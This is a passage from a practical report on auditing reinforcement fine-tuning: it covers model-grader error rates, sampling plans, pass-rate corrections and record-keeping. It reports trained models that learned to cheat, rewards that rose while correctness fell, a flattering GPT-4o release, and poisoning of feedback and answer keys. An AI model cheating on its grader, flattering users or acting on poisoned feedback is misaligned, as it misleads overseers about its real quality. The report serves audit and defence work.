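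| Errors | One time-out, graded at the second attempt |

The auditor can then recalculate the reward as half the verdict score plus half the explanation score, which is 0.875. If the training log shows 0.75 instead, the code is multiplying the two scores, and the auditor needs to find out who decided to do that.

Most of these fields stay the same for a whole run, so the company can store them once under a version number. Any change to the key, the rubric, the grader or the code should create a new version that records the reason for the change and who approved it.

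The company should also rerun the grader on a fixed set of expert-graded answers after each change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that practical guides already recommend this when the grader model changes. If a new grader reverses 18 of 200 verdicts, the experts' grades show how many of the 18 are improvements. But the answers in the fixed set come from an older model, so they can't show whether the newly trained model makes mistakes that the grader misses.

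An audit also needs a record of the raters, and a company that buys labels should ask for one in the contract. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract what 1,603 research papers disclosed about 2,667 rating tasks. The papers described raters' recruitment for 90% of the tasks and their expertise for 87%, but described their training for only 19% and released the guidelines for 34%. A buyer most needs the training details and guidelines to judge whether the raters applied the standard it wanted.

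### Who reviews it

If the team that trains the model is judged by the pass rate, it benefits from a lenient grader, because false passes raise that rate as much as real improvements do. This can distort the grader even when no one is dishonest. Engineers tend to investigate good answers that failed, since those lower the score, and have less reason to look for bad answers that passed. After several rounds of fixes to the grader, it rejects fewer good answers but accepts at least as many bad ones.

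| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Approve the criteria | Subject experts, and a manager who can settle questions of policy |
| Run the training and keep the logs | The training team |
| Draw the audit sample and hold the experts' grades | Someone outside the training team, such as internal audit or quality control |
| Grade the sample | Experts who did not write the key entries in question |
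| Decide on the release | A manager who answers for the model's mistakes |

The auditor should draw the sample without telling the training team which answers it contains, and set the acceptable error rates before seeing any results. In a small company, the department that handles complaints about the model is a good choice of auditor, since it has to deal with every bad answer the grader passed. The auditor also needs the power to delay a release, which OpenAI's expert testers lacked when they had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

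A language model can help search the records, but it should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote or graded the answers. In a small exploratory test on basic programming tasks, Zhang asked two leading models to assess faulty programs that they had written and that had passed a set of tests. The models recognised the faults only weakly.

### How many items to check

After cleaning their data with a model grader, Zhu and Kang checked 100 of its decisions by hand. When they found mistakes, they added the pattern to the grader's instructions, ran it again and drew a new random sample. The last sample contained no errors, from which they concluded, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate was at most 3%. If 3% of the decisions had been wrong, a sample of 100 would have contained no errors less than 5% of the time:

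$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} = 0.048$$

One error in 100 items raises the upper limit on the error rate to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. To get the limit down to 1%, the company would have to check about 300 items and find no errors. It needs a new sample after each repair, because rechecking the same 100 items would show only that those items are now right.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the 100 answers should come from 100 different prompts. If the company takes eight answers to each of about 12 prompts, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.53, as in the study of GRPO groups, the sample provides only as much information as about 21 independent answers. Finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is unlikely to exceed about 13%.

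A purely random sample also contains few of the cases an auditor most wants to see. Suppose a trained model has written 10,000 answers, the grader has passed 9,300 of them, and a second grader disputes 500 of those passes. In this invented plan, experts review 350 answers, which takes about 29 hours at five minutes each:

| Group | Answers | Experts review | Each stands for | Bad answers found | Estimated bad answers |
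|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, undisputed | 8,800 | 150 | 58.7 | 13 | 763 |
| Passed, disputed | 500 | 100 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Failed | 700 | 100 | 7 | 38 | 266 |
| Total | 10,000 | 350 | | | 1,329 |

The grader therefore passed about 1,063 of 1,329 bad answers, a false pass rate of 80%. It also failed about 434 of 8,671 good answers, or 5%. About 87% of answers are good, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 91%. A simple random sample of 350 would have estimated the share of good answers slightly more precisely, but would have included only about 18 disputed passes and 25 failures.

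Reviewing the disputed group helps most to catch rare, serious mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 answers promise a security measure that Copernicus doesn't have. A random sample of 350 would include one or two of them on average, and none about 17% of the time. If 40 of the 50 are among the disputed passes, the 100 answers experts review from that group will include about eight of them.

### Correcting the reported pass rate

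The reported pass rate includes false passes and leaves out false fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, originally to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The grader passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - \text{false fail rate}) + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false pass rate}$$

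Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false pass rate}}{J}$$

For the grader with a false pass rate of 50% and a J of 0.45, a reported pass rate of 86% means a true pass rate of (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 80%.

The error rates are also estimates, which makes the corrected figure less certain. If those rates come from 160 good and 40 bad answers, and the 86% comes from 1,000 new answers, the corrected figure's confidence interval runs from about 70% to 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing such intervals by choosing how many good and bad answers the experts grade.

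*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate the interval by simulation. A model judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers were similar. The researchers redrew the papers at random 10,000 times, varied the model's error rates within their uncertainty each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. A company can do the same with prompts, which also accounts for errors that cluster by prompt.

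In this example, the correction is worse than using the experts' grades directly. The experts judged 160 of 200 answers good, which already gives an estimate of 80%, with an interval of about 74% to 85%. The correction saves work only when a company applies old error rates to new answers that no expert has graded, and it is then valid only if those rates still hold for the new answers.

Fiedler also tests a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's pass rates on a larger set of answers and on the experts' sample. Suppose experts pass 80% of a sample, and the grader passes 86% of the same sample and 88% of 1,000 other answers. If the method adds half of the 2-point difference, the estimate becomes 81%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable even when the grader was poor, while Rogan and Gladen's correction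 became unstable. But how much precision it adds depends on how informative the automated grades are. In this example, 1,000 extra automated grades narrow the margin of error only from about 5.5 points to 4.9.

No formula helps if the grader reports almost no failures and nobody knows how many it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grader caught only about a fifth of the types of failure in agents that carry out transactions for customers. The paper therefore argues that nobody can infer the true failure rate from a reported rate of zero without independent human grades, and that any higher rate from such a grader is too low by an unknown but large amount.

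### Error rates that change with the model

Now suppose the company trains its model and the reported pass rate rises from 86% to 93%. The result depends on which error rates it puts into the formula:

| | Before training | After training, old error rates | After training, new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| False pass rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| False fail rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
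| J | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrected pass rate | 80% | 96% | 87% |

Calculated with the old rates, the model appears to have eliminated four-fifths of its bad answers, but it has eliminated only about a third. If the false pass rate had risen to 85%, the true pass rate would be 80%, the same as before training.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a grader's error rates can change. In the study, 15 models solved problems and judged each other's solutions without an answer key. The grader mentioned earlier, whose rejection of wrong answers fell from 68% to 17%, was Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematical solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false pass rate was therefore 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B. Most graders recognised correct solutions well, whichever model had written them. Weaker solvers often contradicted themselves,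 which made their mistakes easy to spot. Stronger solvers tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

A grader's error rates can differ even when the models it grades are similar in size. When Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to grade biology answers, its J was 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B, although the two values were almost equal on mathematics. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. A company that compares its model before and after training runs the same risk.

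Both studies compare different models, whose mistakes may differ much more than one model's mistakes change during a short training run. There is less direct evidence from training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's own most common answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. They consider such drift a hypothesis for graders that use a trusted answer key.

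The company should have experts grade fresh answers from every version it might release, because measuring the error rates again costs little compared with releasing a worse model. If J has fallen to 0.15, the company should report the experts' pass rate and stop using the correction. With 200 expert-graded answers, the corrected 87% would have a margin of error of about 25 points, compared with 5 for the experts' pass rate.

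### Tampering with feedback

Error rates can also change because someone deliberately corrupts the data that the model learns from, which is called poisoning. The attacker may be a supplier who wants the model to recommend its products, a rater with a grudge, or a group of users who coordinate their ratings.

Sparse feedback is the easiest to corrupt. If a support bot normally gets ten hearts a day, twenty accounts that each add one would supply two-thirds of that day's total. A company can limit how much any one account's ratings count and watch for topics where a few accounts provide most of the ratings.

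Random sampling can easily miss altered entries in an answer key. If someone changes 30 of 10,000 entries, a random check of 100 will miss all of them about 74% of the time. Comparing the current key with the last approved version reveals every change. The auditor should review all the changes since that version and sample only the unchanged entries. The company can help protect the key by requiring a second person to approve any change and by keeping approved versions where the training team can't edit them.

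Harmful examples can also enter the training data by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that researchers first trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only the solutions that really solved the task removed the problem. An audit should therefore include any supervised fine-tuning data the company used before RFT.

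### Published reporting protocols

Researchers have proposed several lists of what to disclose, which a company can use to check its own records or a vendor's:

| | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Recruitment, training, expertise, pay, number of raters per item, guidelines | Only that someone has audited the reference labels | Human grades as the standard for measuring the grader |
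| Grader | Model version, instructions and settings, as a standard still to be developed | Identity, configuration, and a separate grader for evaluation | Quality, measured by J |
| Errors | Agreement between raters | False pass and false fail rates, or J, at the start and end of training | J for each model compared, and the difference between them |
| Training | Not covered | An independent score beside the reward, final and best checkpoints, repeated runs | Not covered |

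Gupta and Joshi's list suits RFT best because it requires error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of the run. It covers almost nothing about the people who produced the answer key, so a company should add Kunilovskaya and colleagues' items on raters. The lists are meant for research papers, so a company also needs to record who could change the grader and who approved the release.

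A checklist has little effect if nobody enforces it. In 2022, the main conferences on language technology introduced one that asks authors about their raters, among other things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting, which then improved more slowly than before. Researchers may already have been adopting the practices it covers. A company can be stricter by refusing to release a model whose record is incomplete.

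### Legal duties in the European Union

The data rules in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make parts of this record compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Copernicus's questionnaire assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

A developer who trains a model for a high-risk system must manage the training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes documenting where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what the developer assumes it measures. The developer must also look for gaps in the data, and for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and address both. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a company would have to show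 that its checks were appropriate. A sampling plan and its results would be useful evidence.

The article was written for labelled datasets and does not mention rewards or graders. An answer key fits its description of labelled data, but it is less clear whether a rubric or a model grader's instructions do. These also determine what the model learns, so a cautious company would document them the same way.

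These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Developers will have to keep the technical documentation, which covers labelling procedures, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Hosted training services and grader models can disappear much sooner, so the company needs its own copy of the records.
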